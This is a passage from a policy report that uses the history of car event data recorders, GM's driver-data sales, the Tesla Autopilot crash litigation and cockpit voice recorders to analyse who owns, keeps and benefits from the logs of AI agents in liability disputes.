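The draft would have required manufacturers to publish enough technical detail for other companies to build their own retrieval tools. Most manufacturers objected, and NHTSA accepted their alternative. Under the final rule, a manufacturer must make sure a tool is on sale within 90 days of the car's first sale, but it can do this through a licensing agreement and keep the technical details private.

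This gave outsiders much better access, though manufacturers still set the terms. NHTSA turned down requests to make all the data in the EDR accessible, and it didn't require a way for owners to read the data directly. It said owners would find it easier to get the data "indirectly", which in practice meant through someone who had the tool. The tool needed the car's identification number to decode the data correctly.

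So in 2006 a police officer with the right equipment and access to a car could read its EDR even when the owner could not. GM proposed a statement explaining this in the owner's manual, and NHTSA adopted a similar one.

### A second attempt at a mandate

In December 2012 NHTSA proposed to make EDRs compulsory after all, starting in September 2014. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that 96% of 2013 models already had some EDR capability. NHTSA still wanted a requirement because it estimated that 8% of 2010 models had no EDR and believed that their manufacturers wouldn't install one unless they had to.

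They did so anyway. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in February 2019 because nearly all new cars had EDRs, and it no longer thought a mandate was worth its limited resources. The last manufacturers to add EDRs may have done so because they expected the proposal to become law, but NHTSA didn't examine their reasons in the withdrawal notice.

The increase from 64% to 99.6% is evidence against Ford's prediction that regulating only equipped cars would lead manufacturers to remove EDRs, but it's weaker evidence than it seems, because NHTSA never tried the rule that Ford and Subaru had objected to. NHTSA instead adopted a cheaper, narrower version, which it later postponed from 2010 to 2012. The history suggests that a standard for voluntary recorders can work if complying costs very little and the companies already want the data.

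### Why owners got title so late

NHTSA said in 2006 that it had no authority to decide many of the privacy questions, including who owned the data and when the police or a court could obtain it. It left those questions to other laws. Ten states had passed laws on event data recorders by then, and most required buyers to be told that the car had one. A later count on the legal news site JD Supra found 17 states with laws protecting the privacy of the data.

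Congress settled the question of title with the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. U.S. Congress' *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), the text of the Senate bill, makes the data the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. This applies whenever the car was built, so it covered millions of EDRs that were already on the road. Nobody else may retrieve the data unless an exception applies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), a report on the bill, describes five exceptions:

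- A court or an administrative authority with jurisdiction authorises it.
- The owner or lessee consents, which can include agreeing to a subscription that describes how the company will retrieve and use the data.
- NHTSA needs the data for an investigation or inspection and doesn't disclose personal information.
- Someone needs the data to decide on or assist an emergency medical response.
- Researchers use the data for traffic safety and don't disclose the driver's identity or the car's identification number.

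By then, about 96% of new cars had EDRs. Legal ownership probably came so late because manufacturers could install the devices without asking anyone, and few drivers had reason to think about a part they never saw. NHTSA's 2012 proposal to mandate EDRs gave them something specific to oppose. The agency received more than 1,000 comments, over 950 from individuals, and most comments raised privacy concerns. Many people wrongly believed that EDRs constantly recorded where they went.

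Congress could have gone further. A House bill that the Congressional Research Service (2014) described would have banned the sale of new cars after 2015 unless their owners could control the recording. The law that passed gave owners title but no switch. For manufacturers that was a much smaller concession, since it didn't require them to redesign anything immediately. (The same law told NHTSA to study how long EDRs should record, which led to the 20-second rule.)

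Ownership also protects drivers less than it might seem to. An owner can refuse to let an insurer download the data, but can't refuse a court order. Utah's law allows the release of data that is subject to discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. After an airbag deploys, the EDR locks the data, so the owner can't record over it by driving on.

Ownership of a car can also change after a crash. Hirst Applegate, a law firm that investigates accidents in Wyoming, points out that federal law requires the consent of "an owner", who may not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. New York's law, reproduced by FindLaw, gives access to whoever owns the car when someone retrieves the data. An insurer that pays for a wrecked car and takes ownership of it could therefore have a strong claim to read the EDR without asking the driver. New York treats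 a lessee as an owner only if the lease is for more than three months, so someone who rents a car for a weekend can't give or refuse consent as an owner.

### GM and the sale of driving data

The Driver Privacy Act covers only event data recorders, as the federal regulation defines them. Many cars now also send data to the manufacturer throughout every trip, so the manufacturer holds that data instead of the car's owner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused GM of abusing this position. Its complaint, *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, alleges two kinds of data sale.

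The first involved location data. From at least 2018, GM recorded the precise position, speed and direction of cars with newer OnStar equipment every three seconds. It expanded the collection from about 500,000 vehicles to about nine million, as one of its contracts required. GM licensed the data to a company, Wejo, which could license it to others for uses such as planning roads, measuring outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

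The second involved driving habits. GM presented its Smart Driver feature as a way for drivers to assess their own driving. Under contracts signed in 2016 and 2019, GM gave the data brokers Verisk and LexisNexis the names and addresses of people enrolled in the feature, with records of their trips, hard braking and speeds above 80 mph. According to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*, the brokers used each car's identification number to match the driving data to a person, and sold reports to insurers. The FTC said that some drivers paid more for insurance or lost it.

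According to the FTC's complaint, the consent GM asked for meant little. GM tried to enrol buyers while they were still at the dealership. One screen offered both Smart Driver and useful alerts about maintenance and theft, with a single button to accept them all, and didn't mention that GM would sell the data. The next screen summarised what the buyer had agreed to but left out Smart Driver. Buyers who tried to decline OnStar's terms at the start saw a warning that they would lose all its services, including automatic help after a crash.

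GM ended Smart Driver in 2024, after the New York Times reported on the sales. In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with some exceptions. It must also let them request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion. FTC officials noted that drivers can still send their driving data directly to an insurer in return for a discount during the ban.

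GM also settled with states. *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a $12.75 million settlement in May, subject to court approval, and said that GM had reportedly made about $20 million nationwide from Verisk and LexisNexis. In October GM agreed to pay $220 million to a coalition of 36 attorneys general, according to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026). A similar case in Texas continues. Together the two settlements are more than 11 times what GM reportedly earned from the two brokers, although the $20 million excludes the location licences.

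Smart Driver data was incriminating for drivers, and GM could sell it, so for years GM had a strong incentive to collect more. That changed when GM faced liability for how it had obtained and sold the data, which had nothing to do with who was at fault in any crash.

California also accused GM of keeping data long after it was needed to run OnStar, and the settlement requires GM to delete most retained driving data within 180 days unless drivers consent. An AI developer that stores personal data from agents could face a similar complaint. Investigators want complete logs, but privacy regulators can object to anyone keeping personal data without a good reason. A company that plans to keep an audit trail therefore needs to state that purpose and get any necessary consent when it starts recording.

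### Who owns an agent's log

Suppose the accounting firm runs its payment agent on servers rented from a cloud host, and the agent sends each request to a model on the developer's servers. The four powers are then divided among three companies, and the people recorded in the log may have none of them.

| | EDR | GM's Smart Driver data | The firm's agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Manufacturer | GM, after the driver enrolled | The firm for its own log, the developer for its servers |
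| Possession | Whoever has the car | GM, then data brokers | The cloud host for the firm's copy, the developer for its own |
| Title | Owner or lessee, since 2015 | Outside the Driver Privacy Act | Depends on contracts and privacy law |
| Access | Anyone with the car and the right tool | GM and its customers | Anyone with the passwords and encryption keys |
| People recorded | The driver | The driver | Employees, clients and suppliers |

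The firm has more control over installation than a car buyer does. If it built the agent's software, it can choose whether to save the messages, and under the OpenTelemetry standard it has to opt in to saving them. If it bought a finished agent product, the seller has probably decided which fields the log contains, so the firm's position is closer to a car buyer's.

The developer has some of the same reasons to record as GM did. Every request already passes through its servers, so keeping a copy costs little beyond storage and security. Its engineers can also use the copy to find faults.

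The cloud host holds the firm's log but can't read it if the firm encrypts it and keeps the key. The host also normally follows its customer's instructions, including instructions to delete, so storing a log with another company doesn't by itself protect it from the firm. To protect the log, the firm would have to give up, for some fixed period, its power to delete it.

A contract can give the firm ownership of everything it sends to the model and everything the model returns. But ownership doesn't oblige the developer to keep a copy, just as the Driver Privacy Act doesn't make an EDR record for longer. Ownership also may not extend to the developer's own records, such as hidden reasoning traces or the history of changes to the model. The firm might own a complete set of messages and still need the developer's help to find out why the model paid a fraudster, because only the developer can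 rerun the same version of the model. Car owners were in a similar position when they needed the manufacturer to read an EDR.

How long the developer keeps its copy can matter more than who owns the data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's default was to keep data for 30 days. If the firm discovered the forged invoice only when the real supplier asked for its money six weeks later, the developer's copy would be gone under that default. Anthropic's longer storage period would apply only if it had detected a breach of its policies, and it might not have detected one in a payment to what looked like an ordinary supplier.

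Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer would normally have no copy of the model's inputs and outputs. An accounting firm has a legitimate reason to want this, because its clients' bank details and tax records would otherwise be stored on another company's servers. But the firm's own log is then the only complete record of those inputs and outputs, and if the firm has left message recording switched off, no complete record exists.

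Zero data retention is in effect an off switch for the developer's recorder, and the deployer asks for it. GM wanted to ban off switches for car recorders, and car buyers never got a legal right to one, but AI developers have offered one to business customers even though they lose evidence. In the worked example, the developer was at fault in only 20% of incidents, so a full log would usually have helped it. A developer that agrees to store nothing can still protect itself by requiring the customer, in the same contract, to keep the messages for a set period and produce them in a dispute. Otherwise, the developer depends on a log that the customer controls and may prefer not to have.

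## Liability allocation: whom the record blames

In the worked example, the developer wants a log and the accounting firm doesn't, because the log would usually show that the firm was at fault. This suggests that a party favours a record when it expects the record to shift blame to someone else.

Car recorders offer a way to test this claim. If it is right, a carmaker should welcome a recorder that shows which pedal the driver pressed, and be warier of one that shows what its own driving software detected. It should also come to favor data it once opposed if that kind of data starts to help it.

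### Toyota and the wrong pedal

By August 2010 Toyota faced hundreds of lawsuits over cars that had reportedly sped up by themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration*, many lawsuits blamed the cars' electronics or software, and people had linked at least 90 deaths to the problem. Toyota had recalled millions of cars because their accelerator pedals could stick or get trapped by floor mats. It denied any electronic fault and said some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

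Investigators had trouble checking this. NHTSA (2011) explains that its staff had relied on the state of the car, the crash scene and people's testimony, none of which reliably showed what a driver did in the last few seconds before a crash. An event data recorder (EDR) could show this, but NHTSA could not read Toyota's EDRs until March 2010. Toyota said that until then it had only one reader in North America, a prototype. NHTSA had ten readers by mid-April.

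Between March and August, NHTSA inspected 58 cars. A car qualified only if it met several conditions:

- It had an EDR that saved data from before the crash. The Camry gained one only in the 2007 model year.
- It had hit something hard enough to trigger the EDR, but not so hard that the impact destroyed the car.
- The crash was recent, because repairing or scrapping a car usually destroys the data.
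- NHTSA's staff could reach the car, and its owner and whoever was holding it agreed to the inspection.

These conditions ruled out most complaints. A keyword search found 6,687 likely complaints of unintended acceleration between January 2000 and July 2010. Only 2,203 of them involved Toyotas whose EDRs could save pre-crash data, and only 579 of those described a crash. Of the 58 cars, 27 came from complaints to NHTSA, ten from police officers and seven from Toyota's own data. The rest came from news reports, insurers, lawyers and other sources.

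In August, officials gave Congress preliminary counts:

| What the EDR showed | Cars |
|---|---|
| No braking before impact | 35 |
| At least partial braking | 14 |
| Brake and accelerator pressed together | 1 |
| Signs of a trapped accelerator | 1 |
| No data | 5 |
| Data from a different incident | 1 |
| Inconclusive data | 1 |

The 14 cars with some braking don't necessarily support their drivers' accounts, because braking in the last second barely slows a car. NHTSA's final report sorted the 58 incidents by cause and concluded that in 39 of them the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake, sometimes along with the brake. In 29 of those 39, the EDR recorded no braking, and in another six it recorded braking only at the very end. NHTSA decided that 12 other incidents weren't unintended acceleration, including several in which a car had left the road at speed with no sign that the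 driver was trying to control it. One accelerator had been trapped, and six cars had no usable data.

One driver said his foot was on the brake when his 2009 Camry lunged through the front of a hair salon. The EDR recorded no braking. It recorded full pressure on the accelerator about a second before impact, and the car's speed rose from about 4 to 20 mph in three seconds.

The data could also support a driver's account. A man in a 2007 Lexus reported that he couldn't stop on a motorway exit despite braking, at one point with both feet. The EDR showed the brake on throughout, an accelerator reading that hardly moved, and a speed of about 50 mph just before impact. Inspectors found that someone had laid an all-weather mat on top of the carpeted one, where it trapped the pedal.

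Critics doubted that EDRs could settle whether the driver or the electronics was at fault. The accelerator reading is a voltage from a sensor, so an electronic fault could look the same as a foot on the pedal. EDRs also aren't designed to find software errors. Canada's transport regulator said its own review of recorder data had not pointed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. NHTSA had also left out about 4,500 complaints by choosing newer cars, although complaints had begun to climb in 2001, when Toyota was introducing electronic throttles.

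To check the readings, NHTSA drove cars on a test track with separate instruments, compared its ten readers with each other, and compared the data with the physical evidence from each crash. It also looked for stored fault codes, but in only 24 of the 58 cars. It found 133 codes and could link none of them to unwanted acceleration.

The brake data is harder to explain away than the accelerator data, because it comes from the brake light switch. If a driver had braked hard all along, a fault would have had to both open the throttle and hide the braking. So the inspections are good evidence that many of these drivers pressed the wrong pedal. They are much weaker evidence about older cars, or about how often drivers were at fault across thousands of complaints, because NHTSA didn't choose the cars at random.

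The findings were very useful to Toyota, whose lawyers could cite a federal investigation in which three-quarters of the readable EDRs supported the company's explanation and only one showed a trapped pedal. Toyota had already begun saying publicly that recorder data suggested drivers were to blame.

A few years earlier, Toyota had repeatedly told judges that EDR readings were too inaccurate to use in court. In 2007 a Toyota official told a New Jersey court that the company "cannot vouch for the reliability of any data downloaded" from EDRs. The change fits the claim about blame but doesn't prove it. Toyota might have changed its mind because NHTSA's tests in 2010 gave everyone better reason to trust the data.

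### A driver convicted with his own car's data

Drivers have more to fear from an EDR. In August 2002 Edwin Matos was driving a Pontiac Trans Am through a residential area of Pembroke Pines, Florida, when he hit a car that was backing out of a driveway. The crash killed the two 16-year-old girls in that car. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the main question at his trial was how fast he had been going.

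The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Matos v. State* (2005) sets out competing estimates of Matos's speed before a crash. His expert estimated about 57 mph. The prosecution's expert calculated 80 to 98 mph from the physics of the collision, and added that the position of the speedometer needle after the crash implied at least 80. The car's event data recorder had logged 114 mph four seconds before the crash and 103 mph within a second of it.

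Matos argued that the data was too novel to use as evidence. At the time, Florida courts asked whether experts in the field generally accepted a new scientific method, so the trial judge held a hearing on that point. Two prosecution witnesses said that crash investigators, insurers and NHTSA all relied on EDRs. Prosecutors also submitted the paper by Chidester and colleagues, which put the error in recorded speed at plus or minus 4%. The defence offered no evidence at the hearing. The judge admitted the data, a jury convicted Matos of two counts of manslaughter, and the appeal court upheld the convictions.

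The EDR replaced a wide range of speed estimates with a single figure at the high end. Other evidence also counted against Matos, since even his own expert estimated that he was driving at nearly twice the limit. The same device would have been his best defence if he had been driving at 35 mph.

General Motors (GM), which built the car and its EDR, had no such stake in the result because nobody was blaming the car. GM could install a device that would sometimes help convict its customers without adding to its own liability, which makes its support for a mandate in 2004 easier to understand.

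### Tesla and the missing snapshot

In those cases, the EDR mostly recorded what the driver did. A car with a driver-assistance system can also record what the manufacturer's software detected and planned, so the data may help to blame the manufacturer. *Benavides v. Tesla* involved a dispute over such data.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

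The car's computer gathered its data from the crash into a package Tesla calls a snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla moments after the crash, and that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receiving it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computer parts to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

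Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's account. Tesla normally lists a snapshot under an identifier for the car's Autopilot computer and stores the files under another identifier for the trip. Its staff searched for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. They did find video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs.

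In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computer parts from the Florida Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found the snapshot within minutes. He also found the message confirming that Tesla had received it.

Tesla then admitted that it had the data all along. It called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs alleged a cover-up, and a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the copy on its servers. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it, but she found the company negligent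 and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

The plaintiffs used the snapshot to make a video of what the car had detected. The car had identified a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At a steady 62 mph, the first distance is a little under two seconds before impact and the second is about 1.3 seconds. The car had also planned a path straight through the Tahoe.

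Both sides said the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that Autopilot had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both arguments could be right, because a driver can be careless and a warning system inadequate in the same crash.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) calls the verdict a departure from earlier cases,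 in which Tesla had succeeded in putting the full blame on drivers.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, and the car had given him one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. Tesla also complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to discuss its handling of the data, and had used the subject to suggest guilt. One of the plaintiffs' experts had told reporters that the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. Judge Bloom had ruled during the trial that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs raise it in closing as a sign that Tesla knew its product was defective.

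She upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July. In a brief of 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Business groups and an insurers' association also supported Tesla that day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding new safety technology.

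The simple form of the claim doesn't fit Tesla well. Its cars upload snapshots automatically, so the company plainly wants the data to exist, even though some of it may show its software failing. Tesla can use the data to improve Autopilot and to defend itself when a driver is to blame. In a fatal crash in Texas, for example, investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A manufacturer in this position would like to have every record and choose which ones outsiders see. Similarly, the accounting firm in the model did best with a log it could produce only when doing so helped the firm.

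Access seems to be getting harder for outsiders. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla was tightening its controls, and that he couldn't recover the data if the same crash happened today. Tighter controls also keep out thieves and hackers, so the change alone doesn't reveal Tesla's motive.

The missing snapshot doesn't reveal it either. Tesla's explanation and the plaintiffs' accusation are both consistent with Tesla having the data and failing to produce it, and the judge who read the evidence did not find bad faith. Electrek reported that in October 2025, in a separate wrongful-death lawsuit, a Florida state judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two orders to hand over material. But Tesla said it had produced similar data in other cases. Nobody can tell how much of the $243 million the jury awarded because of what the snapshot showed, and how much because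 the plaintiffs had to hire a hacker to get it. If the jury awarded a large part because of the hacker, Tesla would have been better off producing the data at the start, even if it was damaging.

### Recorders that show who was driving

Autopilot leaves the driver responsible at all times. More automated systems let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over, so responsibility can pass between the driver and the software several times in one journey. Regulators have required a separate recorder to track these changes.

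UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. Every car with one must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It records when the lane-keeping system switches on and off, and whether the driver turned it off with a button, the steering wheel or a pedal. It also records emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, serious failures, and each request for the driver to take over, with the reason. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version.

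Suppose a car signals its driver to take over at 14:03:10, the driver takes the wheel at 14:03:18, and the car hits a barrier at 14:03:25. The DSSAD would show that the driver had been in control for about seven seconds. If the driver had never taken the wheel, it would show that the software was still in control and that the takeover signal had been on for 15 seconds.

A DSSAD doesn't have to record speed or anything that the cameras detected. The regulation requires its last 30 seconds of entries to be available alongside the data from the car's EDR, which supplies speed and braking. In a crash like the one in Key Largo, a DSSAD could show that the system was on and that the driver had overridden it with the accelerator, but not that the car had detected a pedestrian 116 feet away. The record can therefore clear a carmaker when a person was driving, but it gives little detail about the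 software's decisions when the software was driving.

The regulation also limits how anyone could weaken the record. The data must survive a crash, and anyone with the right equipment must be able to read it through the car's standard diagnostic port. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The manufacturer must protect the data against tampering and erasure.

Governments seem to have done most of the pushing for data storage rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a December 2019 proposal from Japan for the data storage section, and suggested amendments from an association of vehicle inspection bodies and one of accident researchers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group later said that the DSSAD's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. The group accepted that people could use the data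 to decide liability but said this wasn't the primary goal. GlobalAutoRegs also records that when the UK urged the group to finish the DSSAD requirements for a later, broader regulation on automated driving, OICA, the carmakers' international association, agreed. OICA's support is consistent with the claim about blame, but it might also have wanted one common standard instead of many national ones.

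German law links vehicle records to liability much more explicitly. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, explains that cars with this level of automation must store their position, when and for how long the system was in use, and any requests for the driver to take over. These data are meant to establish whether the driver is liable for taking over too late or the system malfunctioned.

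The rest of German traffic law affects who benefits from this data:

- The car's holder, usually its owner, is liable for harm from its operation regardless of fault. A technical defect is normally no excuse. The record can't change what the holder owes the victim.
- The driver is liable too, unless the driver can prove that he or she took proper care. A driver without evidence will usually lose, so a record showing that the system was on and never asked for help is extremely valuable.
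- The manufacturer is liable for defects, including faulty software. A record that the driver ignored a request to take over helps it.
- The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. These claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the car's data.

Drivers have a stronger reason to want this recorder than Matos had to want his EDR, because the law presumes they are at fault. When Germany was drafting the rules, its upper house still objected that the bill pushed too much of the remaining risk onto drivers, according to the Bundestag. Insurers would gain from a fuller record than the law requires, one that showed what the software detected as well as when it was on.

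### Dividing the blame for one payment

An agent's error can involve even more parties than a car crash. Suppose the accounting firm's agent can use a tool provider's service to check whether a bank account belongs to a named supplier. The user is the client's bookkeeper, who sends in invoices and answers the agent's questions. As in the earlier example, the agent pays $5 million to a fraudster. The log could contain evidence against any of these parties.

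| What the log contains | Party most exposed | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt telling the agent to skip the check for past suppliers | The firm, as deployer | The client asked for faster payments |
| A prompt requiring the check, and no call to the service | The developer | The firm should have tested the agent and blocked unchecked payments |
| A call to the service, which wrongly returned "match" | The tool provider | Its contract says that results are only a guide |
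| A result of "no match", then the bookkeeper's approval | The client, through its user | The approval screen didn't show the warning |

More than one party may be at fault. Suppose the tool provider's service returned an unexplained error code, the developer's model treated the code as a pass, the firm had set no rule for errors, and the client's bookkeeper had confirmed the new account number without phoning the supplier. A court might assign 40% of the fault to the firm, 25% to the developer, 15% to the tool provider and 20% to the client. The client would bear $1 million of its $5 million loss and could recover the rest.

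The firm's payment then depends on how the law divides liability. If each defendant owes only its own share, as Tesla did for compensatory damages, the firm pays $2 million. Under joint liability, which California applies to financial losses, the client can collect the whole $4 million from the firm. The firm then has to recover $1.25 million from the developer and $750,000 from the tool provider, and without a log it would struggle to prove that either did anything wrong. Joint liability therefore gives a deployer that shares the blame with others more reason to want the log, especially if the others can afford to pay.

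### How the main rules affect the deployer

Claims are usually based on negligence, so the client has to show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. A deployer that tests its agent and sets sensible limits will want a log because it can prove this, while one that doesn't will want to avoid keeping one. A log can also change what counts as reasonable care. If it contains 30 earlier cases in which the agent treated an error code as a pass, the client will argue that the deployer should have noticed, even if nobody there ever read the log.

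Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongful acts at work, even if the employer was careful. It covers the employee who wrote a careless system prompt or approved the payment. A log that identifies this person doesn't free the firm from paying the client and may give the client the proof it needs, so the firm has less reason to want the log in disputes with outsiders.

An AI agent isn't a legal person or an employee, so this rule doesn't directly cover the agent's own mistakes. If courts or legislators extended it, the firm would pay whenever the agent did something that would be negligent in a human bookkeeper, and good supervision would no longer be a defence. The log would then mainly help the firm show that the agent had acted reasonably or recover money from the developer.

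Contracts can move the loss again through indemnities, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A developer might promise to cover losses from faults in its model, provided that the firm followed the instructions. The firm then has a much stronger reason to keep the log, because it needs the log to prove both the fault and its own compliance. If the firm has instead promised to cover the developer's losses from the firm's use of the agent, the developer can use the log to claim under that promise, so the firm has a reason to keep fewer records.

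Many contracts also cap what a supplier must pay. Suppose the developer's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, which are $60,000. Even with a log that proves the developer's 25% share, the firm would recover only $60,000 of the $1.25 million and bear the other $1.19 million itself. With a low cap, the log does little to help the firm pass on its loss, but the client can still use it against the firm.

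California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the firm could not tell the client that the agent had made its own decision and that nobody was responsible.

Under AB 316, the client still has to prove its case, and the firm can still dispute what caused the loss, argue that it was unforeseeable or show that others were at fault. Those arguments need evidence about what the agent received and did, and much of that evidence is in the log. AB 316 therefore gives a careful deployer more reason to want a log. It also makes having no log less attractive to a careless deployer, who can no longer use a vague story about an unpredictable machine as a defence.

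If AB 316 raised the modelled firm's chance of having to pay when it has no log from 30% to 50%, its expected payment without a log would rise from $30,000 to $50,000 a year. With a log, the expected payment would still be $60,000, but the log's $10,000 operating benefit would offset the difference, leaving the firm equally well off either way. The 50% is invented, and the real effect could be much smaller if courts would have rejected the defence anyway.

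The developer can't use the defence either. With the same assumed increase, the log's value to the developer would rise from $20,000 to $40,000 a year, so the developer would have a stronger reason to put a duty to keep logs in the firm's contract.

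## Evidentiary risk: cockpit recordings in court, in discipline and in the press

Evidentiary risk is the chance that someone will use a record against a person or company, whether in a civil lawsuit, a criminal prosecution, employer discipline or regulatory action, or by making it public. In aviation, these uses threaten different parties.

| Channel | Pilot | Airline | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
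| Civil lawsuit | The airline usually pays | Pays injured passengers and bereaved families | Pays if a part or design was at fault |
| Prosecution | Rare in the US, more of a risk in some other countries | Possible in some countries | Possible in some countries |
| Employer discipline | Dismissal or retraining | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Regulator | Loss of a licence | Fines or limits on flying | Orders to change the design |
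| Publicity | Private talk or last words on the news | Lost customers | Lost orders |

Jim Johnson, a lawyer for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), an American pilots' union, spoke at the National Transportation Safety Board's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004). He said that pilots weren't mainly worried about damages, because employers cover their crews' liability. A pilot may therefore oppose a recording even if it would save the airline millions. An employee who approves an AI agent's payments is in a similar position, with a job to lose but probably no damages to pay.

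### How the cockpit voice recorder came about

The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) was the idea of David Warren, a fuel chemist at a government laboratory in Melbourne. In 1953 Australia's Department of Civil Aviation called him and other experts to a meeting in the city to discuss why Comets, the first jet airliners, were crashing. Sear (2001) recounts in *The ARL 'Black Box' Flight Recorder* that someone suggested a hijacking, and someone else asked how anyone would ever know. Warren had recently seen a pocket recorder that stored sound on steel wire, and had been thinking of using one to copy jazz concerts.

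In April 1954 Warren proposed a loop of wire that would keep the last two minutes of cockpit conversation. He expected crews to object to being recorded, and thought the short recording time would meet their objection. If a flight ended safely, the device would use the taxi in to record over everything said in the air. This protection depended on the recorder's limited capacity, and it disappeared as capacity grew from minutes to hours.

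Warren and his supervisor sent the proposal to manufacturers, government bodies and research laboratories, and later to every Australian airline, but nobody took it up. An instrument maker built a prototype for £600 in 1957. The Department of Civil Aviation replied in 1958 that the recorder had "little immediate use in civil aircraft", and the air force's scientific adviser wrote that it would produce "more expletives than explanations".

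Sear shows that newspapers oversimplified when they later blamed short-sighted officials. In the same letter, the department offered to arrange flight trials if the laboratory developed the device further. Peter Langford, who wrote it, later explained that an aircraft with a recorder was no less likely to crash, and that the department couldn't require equipment that nobody was making. Australia also had few accidents, and an airline manager of the time called the device "a solution looking for a problem". British officials were enthusiastic when Warren visited in 1958, but the electronics company EMI gave up after about six months because it expected development to cost at least as much as it could earn.

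Airlines and officials mostly doubted that the recorder was worth the money or thought someone else should pay for it, and none of these objections was about evidence.

That changed after 10 June 1960, when a Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea off Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The inquiry under Justice Spicer sat for 13 days and couldn't establish the cause. According to *David Warren*, a short official account by the Defence Science and Technology Group, the judge strongly recommended recorders in all airliners. Sear quotes a weaker recommendation, for "continued research to develop a flight recorder", and says the minister for civil aviation announced that airlines would have to install recorders. Sear's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and draws on newspapers and letters from the time. Both accounts say Australia was the first country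 to make recorders compulsory, which Sear dates to 1963.

### What Australian pilots demanded

Pilots objected as soon as the minister made the announcement. A spokesman for the Australian Federation of Airline Pilots said pilots would oppose any use of the device as "a spy flying alongside the pilot". The union accepted that investigators could use recordings when a crew had died, but not that a court could use them against a pilot who had survived. It also complained that pilots would be responsible for a device in their workplace without controlling who heard the recordings.

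The government and the union reached an informal agreement in 1975. A hijacking tested it in February 1983, when a man seized an airliner between Perth and Melbourne. Police wanted the cockpit recording so they could match his voice. The airline refused to hand it over, so the police got a search warrant and took it.

Sear reports that the union then authorised its president, if anyone managed to read the tape, to tell every Australian pilot to switch off the CVR. The police couldn't decode it, so he never gave the order. Nobody had accused the pilots of anything, and the recording would have helped convict a man who had hijacked them. The pilots apparently cared more about keeping the police away from cockpit recordings in general than about what was on this one.

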